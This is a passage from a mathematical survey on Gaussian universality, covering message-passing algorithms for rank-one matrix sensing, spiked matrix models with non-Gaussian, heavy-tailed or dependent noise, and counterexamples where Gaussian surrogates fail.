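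Other work replaces independence with a small amount of randomness in an otherwise structured matrix. Dudeja, Lu and Sen (2022), in *Universality of Approximate Message Passing with Semi-Random Matrices*, proved universality for AMP algorithms without a memory term, for a class of matrices that includes a randomly signed version of a deterministic sine matrix from spin glass theory. Wang, Zhong and Fan (2022), in *Universality of Approximate Message Passing algorithms and tensor networks*, covered symmetric matrices with unequal variances and matrices whose distribution is unchanged by random signs and permutations. In these cases the comparison matrix is usually a rotationally invariant one with the same spectrum.

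Spectral denoisers are not separable, since every entry of σ(R) depends on the whole of R. Lovig and colleagues proved universality for them when the sensing matrices have independent entries and the signal has sufficiently generic singular vectors. In their simulation with a 100×150 signal, 15,000 measurements and a denoiser that shrinks the singular values, Gaussian and random-sign sensing matrices gave nearly identical errors and singular values at every step. The condition on the singular vectors prevents the iterates from putting too much weight on a few entries. It doesn't serve this purpose for the rank-one design with Gaussian x, whose law doesn't change under rotations. For that design, the problematic directions are those with a large eigenvalue, and a denoiser with bounded values can exclude them.

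### The theorem for rank-one designs

Nguyen and colleagues run the same recursion with rank-one matrices and with GOE matrices, keeping the signal, starting point and label noise fixed. They assume the following.

- The sample size n is at most a constant times p.
- The label noise is Gaussian, and the channel is linear.
- The signal energy Tr[S*²]/d stays bounded, and so do the eigenvalues of the starting point.
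- Each σ_t is bounded and has four bounded derivatives, uniformly in d.
- The coefficients of the recursion are bounded, after natural rescaling, and do not depend on the sensing matrices or the noise.

The theorem compares three kinds of quantities after any fixed number of iterations: the overlap Tr[Ŝ_t S*]/d with the signal, the overlap Tr[Ŝ_s Ŝ_t]/d between two iterates, and averages (1/d) Σ_j μ(λ_j) over the eigenvalues of an iterate, for a smooth function μ. Every fixed moment of the difference in each quantity between the rank-one and GOE runs is at most of order d^{−1/2}. The two runs therefore also agree in mean-squared error, which the overlaps determine, and in eigenvalue distribution, which the averages determine. State evolution holds for the rank-one design whenever it holds for the GOE design.

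The comparison holds even when b_t is not the correct memory coefficient. With b_t = 0, the recursion is a form of gradient descent with a denoiser after each step, and the theorem still shows that the two designs give the same limits. However, the simple form of state evolution no longer predicts those limits.

### A budget of d^{−5/2} per swap

The proof uses Lindeberg's exchange argument, replacing one whole sensing matrix at a time. There are roughly d² swaps, so for a total error of order d^{−1/2}, each may change the average of an overlap by at most order d^{−5/2}. Adding one matrix to the data can change an overlap by up to order d^{−3/2}. At d = 100, ignoring constants, one matrix can move an overlap by 0.001, and the average effects of a rank-one matrix and a GOE matrix must agree to within 0.00001.

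To compare the two effects, Nguyen and colleagues remove sample i and run the whole algorithm on the others. These background iterates do not depend on Φ_i. Inserting a candidate matrix Φ, either the rank-one matrix or its GOE replacement, changes the iterates by an amount whose leading part is

Σ_r B_r(Φ) · (error of the background iterate Ŝ_r in predicting label i).

The linear maps B_r describe how a small change at iteration r propagates through later iterations, and they depend only on the background. Apart from the label noise, the prediction error is Tr[Φ(S* − Ŝ_r)], which is linear in Φ. The product is therefore quadratic in Φ, and its average depends only on the covariance, which the two designs share.

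The remaining terms are smaller but still too large to ignore. Some, such as the effect on the squared length of an iterate, are quartic in Φ, and the proof handles them by showing that quadratic forms in a rank-one matrix stay close to their averages. Others come from the curvature of the denoiser, which is why the proof requires four bounded derivatives. Expanding the spectral map to fourth order separates these contributions, and the quadratic part needs a second round of moment matching.

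These estimates control averages, but the theorem compares the random quantities themselves. The Efron–Stein inequality bounds the variance of a function of independent inputs by the sum of the expected squared changes from redrawing each input separately. With about d² samples and changes of order d^{−3/2}, the standard deviation is at most of order √(d² · d^{−3}) = d^{−1/2}, the same order as the error from the swaps.

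### Simulations with and without a spike

Nguyen and colleagues first tested a signal with three quarters of its eigenvalues equal to +1 and the rest equal to −1. They set d = 500, took as many measurements as the signal has free entries (125,250), and used noise variance 0.5 and a shifted hyperbolic tangent as the denoiser. Over eight iterations and 50 paired trials, the average errors under the two designs were nearly identical to each other and to the state evolution prediction. The overlaps between the errors of different iterations also followed the prediction, which is a stricter test because they depend on the joint distribution of several iterations.

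They then measured how fast the difference between the two designs shrinks, using ten dimensions from 100 to 2,000 and 200 paired trials at each. They ran one iteration with n = p/4 and compared the balanced-energy signal above with a signal that has one eigenvalue 0.75√d and a bounded bulk, so the spike holds 56% of the energy. The table gives the fitted exponent of d in the root-mean-square difference.

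| Quantity after one iteration | Bounded spectrum | With a spike |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the signal | −1.01 | −1.10 |
| Average squared eigenvalue | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Average cubed eigenvalue | −1.00 | −0.45 |

For the bounded spectrum, the differences shrink at a rate of about 1/d, much faster than the theorem guarantees. For the cubic statistic with a spike, the difference shrinks at close to the guaranteed rate, which suggests that no exponent better than 1/2 holds for every signal the theorem allows.

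A short calculation shows where the slower rate comes from. The average cubed eigenvalue of R_0 contains, for every sample, the term

(d/(2n))³ y_μ³ Tr[Φ_μ³]/d.

A rank-one Φ has one eigenvalue near √d, so Tr[Φ³] is close to d^{3/2}. If the signal has a spike a√d, the label contains a(g² − 1) with g standard Gaussian, and the average of y³ is close to 8a³. Summing over n samples gives a³/(α²√d), while the corresponding term under the GOE is negligible. Nguyen and colleagues derive the same limit for the bulk eigenvalues, after removing the largest one, and their simulations approach it as d grows. For a signal with bounded spectrum, the average of y³ is of order 1/√d, so the term is of order 1/d. The average squared eigenvalue keeps its fast rate probably because the bulk in this experiment is symmetric, and squaring removes the effect of a slight asymmetry.

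The difference in R_t vanishes as d grows, even though the spike leaves the labels clearly non-Gaussian at every d. With a linear channel, the labels affect R_t only through sums over about d² samples, each with a small weight, and to leading order these sums depend on second moments. A label's skewness enters only through products in which the same sample appears three times, and these terms sum to order d^{−1/2}.

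This kind of universality has limited practical value for a spiked signal. A bounded denoiser cannot produce an eigenvalue of order √d, so the algorithm never recovers the spike, and its error per dimension stays at or above a² in the limit. For a = 0.75, this lower bound is 0.56, out of a total signal energy of 1.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not cover the Bayes-optimal denoiser, which is neither bounded nor four times differentiable. It also does not cover the full algorithm of Maillard and colleagues, which estimates its coefficients from the data as it runs. Nguyen and colleagues tested the optimal denoiser with fixed coefficients on Wishart signals at d = 500, and the eigenvalue distributions under the two designs agreed through eight iterations.

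This gap looks narrow for signals with bounded spectrum, because the eigenvalues of S* + √v Z lie in a bounded interval, where a smooth bounded function can closely approximate the optimal denoiser. In the GOE example with v = 1, the eigenvalues stay within about ±2.83, so smoothly capping λ/2 beyond |λ| = 3 changes nothing in the limit. AMP with such a function should get arbitrarily close to the optimal error on rank-one data if state evolution has a single fixed point. A proof for the exact denoiser would need new stability estimates, because the published argument uses global bounds on the derivatives.

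Whether universality holds for nonlinear channels is also open. In a test with labels rounded to −1, 0 or 1, the squared lengths of the iterates agreed to within 0.002 at d = 1,000 when the signal had a bounded spectrum, but when it had a dominant spike, the gap did not shrink as d grew. Nguyen and colleagues expect universality to hold for nonlinear channels when the signal's eigenvalues are bounded.

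The constants in the theorem depend on the number of iterations T in an unspecified way. In the GOE example above, four iterations come within 0.002 of the limit, and a fixed T is enough for any fixed accuracy. Comparing the points the algorithm converges to at finite d would need T to grow with d, which requires controlling how the errors from single swaps accumulate. The theorem also compares only overlaps and eigenvalue averages, so it does not cover, for instance, single entries of the estimate.

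The rank-one design collects the degree-two polynomials of a Gaussian vector, and analogous designs exist for every higher degree. Researchers have proved Gaussian equivalence for the spectra of these designs and for the training and test errors of fitted models. Nguyen and colleagues know of no earlier equivalence theorem for iterative algorithms at any degree, and theirs covers only degree two.

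## Spiked matrices with non-Gaussian noise

In the spiked matrix model, a Gaussian matrix has to replace the noise instead of a design. For a rank-one signal of strength r, the data are

Y = √r v vᵀ + W,

where v is a unit vector and W_ij = ω_ij/√d, with independent ω_ij of mean zero and variance σ². The natural stand-in for W is σ times a GOE matrix, which has the same variances off the diagonal. It correctly predicts the behaviour of the leading eigenvector of Y, but it usually overstates the error of the best estimator. For that error, the right GOE matrix has a smaller variance, equal to one over the Fisher information of the noise.

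### Matching the variance for the leading eigenvector

A number λ outside the spectrum of W is an eigenvalue of Y exactly when

√r vᵀ(λI − W)⁻¹v = 1.

As d grows, the quadratic form vᵀ(λI − W)⁻¹v converges to G(λ), the average of 1/(λ − t) over the limiting eigenvalue distribution of W. For σ² = 1 this distribution is the semicircle on [−2, 2], and G(λ) + 1/G(λ) = λ. Setting G(λ) = 1/√r gives an eigenvalue at

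λ = √r + 1/√r.

Since G(λ) is at most 1 for λ ≥ 2, this eigenvalue separates from the others only if r > 1. Its eigenvector is proportional to (λI − W)⁻¹v, and the squared inner product with v tends to −1/(r G′(λ)) = 1 − 1/r. For r ≤ 1, the leading eigenvector is asymptotically uncorrelated with v. The change at r = 1 is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. For general σ², the threshold is r > σ² and the squared overlap is 1 − σ²/r.

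Only the variance appears because, provided that large entries are rare enough, the other properties of the entries affect neither the semicircle law nor the limit of the quadratic form. Capitaine, Donati-Martin and Féral (2007), in *The largest eigenvalues of finite rank deformation of large Wigner matrices*, proved the eigenvalue formula for symmetric noise laws that satisfy a Poincaré inequality. Pizzo, Renfrew and Soshnikov (2011), in *On Finite Rank Deformations of Wigner Matrices*, weakened the conditions to bounded fifth moments off the diagonal and bounded third moments on it. Renfrew and Soshnikov (2012), in *On Finite Rank Deformations of Wigner Matrices II*, needed only fourth moments when v is spread over many coordinates.

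The variances need not be equal. Chen and Kunisky (2025), in *Universal entrywise eigenvector fluctuations in delocalized spiked matrix models*, state the same limits for independent entries whose variances are of comparable size and sum to 1 in each row, under a tail condition that implies finite moments of all orders. When the row sums differ, the threshold changes. According to *BBP transition and the leading eigenvector of the spiked Wigner model* (2026), a wider spread of variances in some cases lowers the signal strength needed for detection.

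### Matching the Fisher information for the best estimate

To find the optimal error, rescale the data to y_ij = √d Y_ij and the signal to s*_i = √d v_i, so that the s*_i are of order one. Each observation then comes from a channel P_out(y | w) with

w_ij = √r s*_i s*_j/√d.

A single w_ij is of order 1/√d, so each observation says almost nothing by itself, and only the behaviour of the channel near w = 0 matters. Let T_ij be the derivative of log P_out(y_ij | w) with respect to w at w = 0, called the score, and let T′_ij be the second derivative. Then

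log P_out(y_ij | w) = log P_out(y_ij | 0) + T_ij w + ½ T′_ij w² + O(w³).

The cubic remainders are of order d^{−3/2}. There are about d²/2 of them, so they add up to at most order √d, which is negligible compared with the d unknowns. The second derivatives enter only through a sum over all pairs, so we can replace each with its average, −F, where

F = E[T²] under P_out(· | 0)

is the Fisher information of the channel at zero. What remains of the log-likelihood is

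Σ (T_ij w_ij − ½ F w_ij²) = −(F/2) Σ (T_ij/F − w_ij)² + terms that do not involve w.

This is the log-likelihood of a Gaussian channel with observations T_ij/F and noise variance Δ = 1/F. Under the true signal, T_ij/F has mean close to w_ij and variance close to 1/F. Its distribution is not Gaussian, but swapping one entry for a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance changes the free entropy by order d^{−5/2}, so all of the roughly d²/2 swaps together change it by at most order d^{−1/2}.

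*MMSE of probabilistic low-rank matrix estimation* (Lesieur, Krzakala and Zdeborová, 2015) derived this equivalence from a heuristic analysis of approximate message passing. The algorithm for a general channel is the Gaussian one applied to the score matrix, and the channel affects the state evolution only through Δ. *Mutual Information in Rank-One Matrix Estimation* (Krzakala, Xu and Zdeborová, 2016) proved that the mutual information per unknown is the same as for GOE noise of variance Δ, up to an error of order 1/√d. The theorem assumes signal entries with finitely many possible values, a score with a bounded third absolute moment, and bounded second and third derivatives of log P_out at w = 0. *Fundamental limits of Non-Linear Low-Rank Matrix Estimation* (Mergny, Ko and colleagues, 2024) notes that the optimal errors also agree in the limit.

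In matrix sensing, by contrast, each projection Tr[ΦS*] is of order one, so the optimal error depends on the whole channel through the function Ψ_out, and universality applies only to the design.

The channel can also produce yes-or-no observations instead of adding noise to the signal. Suppose d people belong to two hidden groups, s*_i = ±1, and each pair is linked with probability ½ + w_ij. The Fisher information at w = 0 is 4, so Δ = 1/4 and the groups become detectable at r = 1/4. With d = 10,000, this threshold corresponds to linking probabilities of 0.505 within groups and 0.495 between them. The score is a linear function of a yes-or-no observation, so the two matching rules agree here.

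### Logistic noise

For a channel that adds noise with density p, P_out(y | w) = p(y − w), and the score is −p′(y)/p(y). The standard logistic distribution has density

p(y) = e^{−y}/(1 + e^{−y})²

and variance π²/3 ≈ 3.29. Its score is tanh(y/2) = 2U − 1, where U = 1/(1 + e^{−y}) is the distribution function evaluated at y. For y drawn from the logistic distribution, U is uniform on [0, 1], so

F = E[(2U − 1)²] = 1/3 and Δ = 3.

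The leading eigenvector of Y therefore behaves as it would under GOE noise of variance 3.29, while the best estimator does as well as it would under GOE noise of variance 3. For 3 < r ≤ 3.29, the leading eigenvector is useless in the limit, even though the data contain enough information to estimate the signal.

The gap is easy to quantify above both thresholds when the signal entries are standard Gaussian. The optimal overlap q in the equivalent problem is the one attained when estimating a single entry s* from √(rq/Δ) s* + ζ, with ζ standard Gaussian noise. For a Gaussian s* this gives

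q = (rq/Δ)/(1 + rq/Δ), so q = 1 − Δ/r.

At r = 4 the optimal overlap is 0.25. The squared overlap of the raw eigenvector is 1 − 3.29/4 = 0.18.

### Transforming the entries first

A simple procedure closes this gap: apply a function f to every rescaled entry, then take the leading eigenvector of the transformed matrix. Since w_ij is small,

f(ω_ij + w_ij) ≈ f(ω_ij) + f′(ω_ij) w_ij.

Take f with E[f(ω)] = 0. The transformed matrix is approximately another spiked matrix, with noise variance E[f²] and with the signal multiplied by E[f′]. By variance matching, its leading eigenvector carries information if

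r · (E[f′])²/E[f²] > 1.

Integration by parts gives E[f′(ω)] = E[f(ω) T(ω)], where T = −p′/p is the score. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio (E[f′])²/E[f²] is at most E[T²] = F, with equality when f is proportional to T. The score is therefore the best transformation, and it lowers the threshold from r = σ² to r = 1/F. For logistic noise, the resulting method uses the top eigenvector of the matrix with entries tanh(y_ij/2).

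The choice f(y) = y leaves the data unchanged and gives the ratio 1/σ². Therefore Fσ² ≥ 1, with equality only if the score is linear, which means the noise is Gaussian. So Gaussian noise is the hardest case among smooth noise laws with a given variance.

| Noise ω | Threshold for the raw matrix (σ²) | Threshold after the score transformation (1/F) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | 3.29 | 3 |
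| Laplace, density e^{−\|y\|}/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Random sign plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Cauchy | none (infinite variance) | 2 |

The score of Laplace noise is the sign of y, which limits the influence of large entries. Lesieur and colleagues used this example to show that the score matrix can have an informative eigenvector when Y has none. The Cauchy score 2y/(1 + y²) almost removes the largest entries. When the noise is a random sign plus a small Gaussian, the score subtracts the nearer of +1 and −1 and leaves only the small Gaussian part. If the noise were exactly ±1, one could recover the signal from the entries without error.

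Perry, Wein and colleagues (2018), in *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I*, proved that the transformed matrix has an isolated eigenvalue exactly when r > 1/F. They assume that the noise has a positive density with three continuous derivatives, a score that grows at most polynomially, and enough finite moments, and that the signal has no large coordinates. In their example with bimodal noise, d = 1,200 and r = 0.81, only the transformed matrix has an isolated eigenvalue. They also proved that the squared overlap between the corresponding eigenvector and v is at least (1 − 1/√(rF))². For logistic noise at r = 4, this bound is only 0.02, while variance matching on the transformed matrix predicts a squared overlap of 0.25.

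Conversely, they proved that under smoothness conditions on the noise, if v is uniform on the sphere or has entries ±1/√d, no test can reliably distinguish a spiked matrix from pure noise when r < 1/F. For very sparse signals, other methods can succeed below the leading eigenvector's threshold, even with Gaussian noise. Fisher matching still holds in that case because it concerns the whole posterior, not a particular algorithm.

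These proofs do not cover the Laplace score because it is discontinuous. *Linear Spectral Statistics for Entrywise-Transformed Spiked Wigner Matrices* (2026) studies sums over the eigenvalues of transformed matrices for rougher functions and general noise laws.

### Channels without a first-order signal

Fisher matching breaks down when F = 0. For example, suppose the experimenter observes only the absolute value y_ij = |ω_ij + w_ij|, with standard Gaussian ω_ij. The law of y_ij is the same for w_ij and −w_ij, so the score at zero vanishes. The next order still carries information, since

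y_ij² − 1 = w_ij² + 2 w_ij ω_ij + (ω_ij² − 1),

where the last term has variance 2. Because w_ij² = (r/d) s*_i² s*_j², this is approximately a spiked matrix with signal entries s*_i², but r now has to grow like √d for the signal to be visible.

Mergny and colleagues proved more generally that if the k-th derivative of log P_out is the first that does not vanish at w = 0, then r must grow like d^{1−1/k}, and the optimal error for the signal with entries (s*_i)^k equals that of an equivalent Gaussian model. This model can be uninformative. In the absolute-value example, a signal with entries ±1 has squares all equal to 1, so the observations at this scale contain no information about the signs. When the model is informative, the transformation helps. In their simulations with d = 4,000, the leading eigenvector of the transformed matrix appeared at lower signal strength than that of Y, and approximate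 message passing on the transformed matrix reached the optimal error.

### A wrong prior or noise model

Both matching rules are special cases of a result about analysts who use the wrong model. *Estimating rank-one matrices with mismatched prior and noise* (Guionnet, Ko and colleagues, 2023) considers an analyst who assumes a prior P_X for the signal entries and a log-likelihood g(y, w), while the data come from a different prior and from the channel P_out. To shorten the formulas, we absorb √r into the signal entries, so that w_ij = s_i s_j/√d for a candidate s.

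They prove that the analyst's free entropy converges to that of a modified Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. The original model, from the physics of disordered magnets, consists of many variables that interact in pairs through independent Gaussian couplings ζ_ij. The modified version gives each candidate s a weight proportional to P_X(s) e^{H(s)}, with

H(s) = Σ_{i<j} [β ζ_ij s_i s_j/√d + (β_SNR/d) s_i s_j s*_i s*_j + (β_S/(2d)) s_i² s_j²].

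The second term pulls s towards the true signal, and the third depends only on the size of s. The assumed and true channels enter through three numbers, which are averages over y drawn from P_out(· | 0):

β² = E[(∂_w g)²], β_SNR = E[∂_w g · ∂_w log P_out], β_S = E[∂_w² g],

with all derivatives taken at w = 0. For the correct channel, β² = β_SNR = −β_S = F, which is Fisher matching again.

Now suppose the noise is logistic, but the analyst assumes it is Gaussian with variance τ². Then ∂_w g = y/τ² at w = 0. Since E[y T(y)] = 1 for additive noise, the three numbers are

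β² = σ²/τ⁴, β_SNR = 1/τ², β_S = −1/τ², with σ² = 3.29.

If the analyst assumes the correct variance, so that τ² = σ², all three parameters equal 1/σ² up to sign, as they do in a correctly specified Gaussian problem with variance 3.29. Assuming Gaussian noise of the correct variance therefore leads to variance matching, and the loss from the wrong assumption is the difference between 3.29 and 3. If the assumed variance is also wrong, β² no longer equals β_SNR, and no correctly specified Gaussian problem is equivalent.

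The theorem requires bounded signals, smooth log-likelihoods and E[∂_w g(y, 0)] = 0, which for an assumed Gaussian channel means that the noise has mean zero. If this average is not zero, the free entropy diverges. The limit is harder to compute than in the matched case because the true signal is no longer interchangeable with a posterior draw, so the overlap between two draws need not settle at a single value. Guionnet and colleagues give the limit as an optimisation over possible distributions of this overlap, following Parisi's formula for the original Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. They also derive the exponential rate at which the probability of an atypical overlap with the signal decays. When the most likely overlap is unique, it depends on the channels only through the three numbers.

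### Fluctuations when the spike sits on few coordinates

Variance matching determines where the outlying eigenvalue settles, but not always how it fluctuates around that point. Let v = (1, 0, …, 0) and σ² = 1, and let W′ be the matrix W without its first row and column. Eliminating all coordinates except the first shows that the outlying eigenvalue solves

λ = √r + W₁₁ + Σ_{j,k≥2} W_1j [(λI − W′)⁻¹]_jk W_k1.

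The double sum is close to G(λ) with approximately Gaussian fluctuations of order 1/√d. The single entry W₁₁ = ω₁₁/√d is of the same order, and nothing averages it out. Solving for small deviations gives

√d · (r/(r − 1)) · (λ₁ − √r − 1/√r) → ω₁₁ + Gaussian noise of variance 2/(r − 1) + (κ − 3)/r,

where κ is the fourth moment of the off-diagonal ω_ij. Capitaine and colleagues proved this form of the limit. By Cramér's theorem, it can be Gaussian only if ω₁₁ is Gaussian.

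For example, let the entries of W be ±1/√d off the diagonal and ±√(2/d) on it, so that their variances match the GOE. At r = 4 and d = 2,500, the distribution of the outlying eigenvalue has two peaks, at about 2.479 and 2.521, each with standard deviation 0.006. Under the GOE it has one peak at 2.5, with standard deviation 0.024.

If v is spread evenly over all coordinates, no single noise entry matters and the fluctuations are the same as for the GOE. A follow-up paper, *Central limit theorems for eigenvalues of deformations of Wigner matrices* (Capitaine, Donati-Martin and Féral, 2009), shows that for spikes that occupy far fewer than √d coordinates, the fluctuations match the GOE if and only if the largest coordinate of v tends to zero. The one-dimensional CLT condition for designs with independent entries restricts directions in a similar way.

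Chen and Kunisky proved a counterpart for the entries of the leading eigenvector. If no coordinate of v is much larger than 1/√d, the distribution of any product of two entries of the eigenvector depends only on the first two moments of the noise. When the noise variances also match the GOE, the entries behave on average like a multiple of v plus independent Gaussian noise. With the eigenvector scaled to length √d and its global sign fixed, entry i is approximately

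√(1 − 1/r) s*_i + √(1/r) ζ_i.

If the s*_i are ±1, rounding each entry to its sign gives the wrong sign with probability P(ζ > √(r − 1)), which is 13% at r = 2.25. This error rate is the same for random-sign noise as for Gaussian noise.

### Heavy tails and sparse noise

When the noise has finite variance but a heavy tail, or its distribution changes with d, the leading eigenvector can fail completely to recover the signal. Let each off-diagonal W_ij be ±1 with probability 1/(2d) each and zero otherwise. The variance is 1/d, as in the GOE, but a typical row has only about one nonzero entry. If a row has k nonzero entries, the largest eigenvalue of the noise is at least about √k. At d = 10,000, the row with the most nonzero entries usually has 6 or 7, so the largest eigenvalue is at least about 2.45. A signal with r = 2 should produce a smaller eigenvalue, 2.12, so the leading eigenvector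 concentrates near that row instead of aligning with the signal.

*Estimating Rank-One Spikes from Heavy-Tailed Noise via Self-Avoiding Walks* (Ding, Hopkins and Steurer, 2020) constructs an estimator that works for every r > 1 and assumes only that the noise entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1/d. Computing the leading eigenvector amounts to taking a high power of Y, and the (i, j) entry of Y^ℓ is a sum over all ℓ-step walks from i to j, where each walk contributes the product of the entries along it. Walks that use the same entry repeatedly raise it to a high power, which lets a few huge entries dominate the sum. The estimator keeps only the walks that never repeat an index, so each entry of Y appears at most once in any product, and bounding the variance of the sum requires only second moments.

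A rough count shows why walks of logarithmic length are enough. There are about d^{ℓ−1} such walks between two indices. The noise products of different walks are uncorrelated, each with variance d^{−ℓ}, so the noise in each sum has variance about 1/d. For a signal with entries ±1/√d, the signal part of each sum has absolute value r^{ℓ/2}/d. Over all d² pairs, the squared signal adds up to r^ℓ and the squared noise to d. The signal therefore dominates when ℓ > log d/log r, which is 13.3 for r = 2 and d = 10,000. Ding and colleagues make this argument rigorous, including the cross terms, for signals whose coordinates are not too large. They compute the sums in polynomial time by a randomised method called colour coding. They also construct noise laws for which truncating the large entries of Y fails.

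If the noise law is known, the analyst may do better than r = 1. In the sparse example above, most noise entries are zero, so most entries of Y contain only signal. For fixed smooth laws, Fisher matching requires conditions on the score but not finite moments of the noise, so it gives a finite threshold even for Cauchy noise.

With a fixed average number of nonzero entries per row, the spectrum of the raw matrix depends on more than the variance. *Sparse corruption in low-rank matrix inference* (2025) finds that the transition point depends on the average number of nonzero entries and on the distribution of their values. *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (2026) treats the case where both the noise and the signal are sparse.

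### Dependent noise

If the entries of W depend on one another, even the spectrum of the noise can differ from the semicircle. A common model for such noise is

W = U diag(t_1, …, t_d) Uᵀ,

where U is a uniformly random orthogonal matrix and the eigenvalues t_i have a given limiting distribution. The law of W does not change under rotations, so the model is called rotationally invariant. The equation G(λ) = 1/√r for the outlying eigenvalue remains valid, as does the squared overlap −1/(r G′(λ)), but G is now the average of 1/(λ − t) over the new eigenvalue distribution.

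Take eigenvalues spread evenly over [−√3, √3], which have variance 1. Each off-diagonal entry of W is still close to Gaussian with variance 1/d, so neither the variance nor the Fisher information of a single entry reveals anything unusual. However,

G(λ) = (1/(2√3)) log((λ + √3)/(λ − √3))

grows without bound as λ approaches √3, so an outlying eigenvalue appears for every r > 0. At r = 1 it sits at 1.84, and its eigenvector has squared overlap 0.40 with the signal. Under the GOE with the same variance, the overlap at r = 1 is zero.

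The best algorithm changes as well. For independent Gaussian noise, approximate message passing multiplies by Y and applies a scalar function to each entry of the result. *Optimality of Approximate Message Passing for Spiked Matrix Models* (Dudeja, Liu and Ma, 2026) treats rotationally invariant noise with a sufficiently smooth eigenvalue density. Its algorithm also applies a nonlinear function to the eigenvalues of Y in each iteration, and Dudeja, Liu and Ma proved that the optimal version has the smallest limiting error in a broad class of iterative algorithms with the same number of steps. They also conjectured equations for the Bayes-optimal error, and Barbier and colleagues separately obtained the same equations with the replica method.

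Chen, Skerk and colleagues obtained the corresponding formula for rectangular matrices in *Information-Theoretic Limits for Rectangular Spiked Matrix Models with Rotationally Invariant Noise* (October 2026). They also used the replica method, so the formula lacks a full proof. Their equations match the fixed points of a message-passing algorithm of the same type, so the algorithm should be optimal when the fixed point is unique. In some of their examples there are several fixed points, and the algorithm stops at a larger error than the predicted optimum.

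In these models the noise enters only through its limiting eigenvalue distribution, so a rotationally invariant matrix with the same spectrum replaces the GOE. This replacement requires the eigenvectors of the noise to be generic relative to the signal. Independent entries would guarantee this to leading order, but dependent noise need not satisfy it. For instance, a strong common factor in the noise can produce an outlying eigenvalue, and the leading eigenvector of Y may then align with that factor instead of the signal.

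## Counterexamples: solutions along non-Gaussian directions

Saeed and Montanari's theorem on the minimum training loss requires every candidate to lie in a domain of Gaussianity. They also give two small problems that violate only this requirement. In each problem, the real design and its surrogate have different minimum losses. Both designs have mean zero and identity covariance, so the surrogate is a standard Gaussian vector.

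### Evenly spread candidates that all cost 1

Let x have a single nonzero coordinate, at a uniformly random position, with value √p or −√p with equal probability. Each coordinate has variance 1, because it is nonzero with probability 1/p and its square is then p. The candidates are the 2^p vectors θ with each entry equal to 1/√p or −1/√p, and the loss is |θᵀx|.

The projection θᵀx multiplies the nonzero coordinate of x by one entry of θ, so it is always 1 or −1. Every candidate has loss exactly 1 on every sample, so the minimum is 1. Under the surrogate, the projection on a fixed candidate is a standard Gaussian, whose average absolute value is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. The surrogate's minimum is therefore at most about 0.80. Minimizing over all 2^p candidates can lower it further, but when n = p, a union bound shows that it stays above about 0.24.

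Under this design, θᵀx is, up to sign, a random draw from the list √p θ_1, …, √p θ_p, so it is close to Gaussian only if the list looks like a Gaussian sample. Here the list contains only 1 and −1, so θᵀx is not close to Gaussian. If the entries of x were independent, θᵀx would be nearly Gaussian because no coordinate of θ is large.

### One coordinate that costs nothing

In the other example the entries of x are independent random signs, the candidates are all unit vectors, and the loss favours projections close to 1 or −1:

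ℓ(t) = |1 − |t|| for |t| ≤ 2, and ℓ(t) = 1 for |t| > 2.

The basis vector e_1 = (1, 0, …, 0) projects x onto its first coordinate, which is always 1 or −1. The loss at e_1 is zero on every sample, so the minimum loss is zero for any n.

Under the surrogate, every fixed unit vector has expected loss E ℓ(Z) ≈ 0.52. The fitted vector can have a lower training loss because it depends on the samples, by an amount that depends on n/p. If p exceeds 2n by a fixed proportion, the minimum training loss under the surrogate is also zero. This is because, for any choice of signs, the shortest vector whose projections on the n samples equal those signs has squared length close to n/(p − n), which is below 1. Adding a suitable vector orthogonal to all the samples brings the length up to 1 without changing the projections.

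With many samples per unknown, this is no longer possible. Saeed and Montanari use the standard bound that, over all unit vectors at once, the average training loss differs from its expectation by at most a constant times √(p/n). The surrogate's minimum is therefore at least 0.52 minus this amount, so it is positive when n/p is large.

Let n = 100p. A grid of at most 21^p points covers the unit sphere to within distance 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average loss at a single grid point falls more than t below 0.52 with probability at most e^{−2nt²}. For any t above 0.124, the union bound over the grid tends to zero as p grows. Moving from a grid point to a nearby unit vector changes the average loss by at most about 0.11. With probability tending to one, the surrogate's minimum is therefore at least 0.28, whereas the minimum for random signs is zero.

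Unlike e_1, the surrogate's minimiser is spread over many coordinates. Rotating Gaussian samples does not change their law, so the minimiser has no preferred direction, and its largest coordinate is typically about √(2 log p / p). The theorem applies to the set of unit vectors whose coordinates are all below p^{−1/4} in absolute value, and over this set the random-sign design and the surrogate have the same limiting minimum. The random-sign design therefore attains a lower limiting minimum only through vectors with a large coordinate.

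The surrogate's minimum is therefore too high with random signs and too low with the single-coordinate design. With random signs, the search set includes many Gaussian directions, so the surrogate's minimum is still an upper bound on the real one. With the single-coordinate design, no candidate has a Gaussian projection, so the surrogate gives no bound. The coordinates of x are strongly dependent in one example and independent in the other, but in both, when n/p is large, all the minimisers lie along directions where θᵀx is not close to Gaussian.

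### Is the condition necessary?

Saeed and Montanari call the condition "essentially necessary". Whether that is right depends on whether the loss is fixed.

If universality holds on a search set for every non-negative bounded Lipschitz loss and every closed subset, the set can contain only directions with asymptotically Gaussian projections. Suppose instead that the projection on some sequence of directions θ_p in the set is not asymptotically Gaussian. Then the average of some bounded Lipschitz function differs between the two designs by an amount that does not vanish. If the loss is this function, plus a constant to make it non-negative, and θ_p is the only candidate, the law of large numbers implies that the minimum converges to a different value under each design. The two examples show that universality can also fail in problems with many candidates.

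For a fixed loss, the condition can be much stronger than needed, most clearly for squared loss. In unpenalised least squares with n > p and noise variance σ², the minimum training loss has mean σ²(1 − p/n) for any design with linearly independent columns, because the fit removes p of the n noise dimensions. This holds even if θ* = e_1 and the entries of x are random signs, in which case the fit has a coordinate near 1 and its projections on new samples are far from Gaussian. Koehler and Sohn's result on the squared error of ellipsoid fitting is another example, since it allows spectral spikes.

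In *Lasso Universality Under Linearly Dependent Covariates in the Sparse Regime*, Mesforush and Parhi (2026) prove Gaussian universality for the Lasso with sparse signals and non-Gaussian covariates. Sparse regression is a natural place to look for failures because, with random-sign covariates, a fit with k equal nonzero coefficients has projections with excess kurtosis −2/k, which vanishes only if k grows. Their design has linear dependence between rows as well as between columns, whereas Saeed and Montanari need independent rows. The result fits the pattern that second moments are often enough for squared loss, which the Lasso uses.

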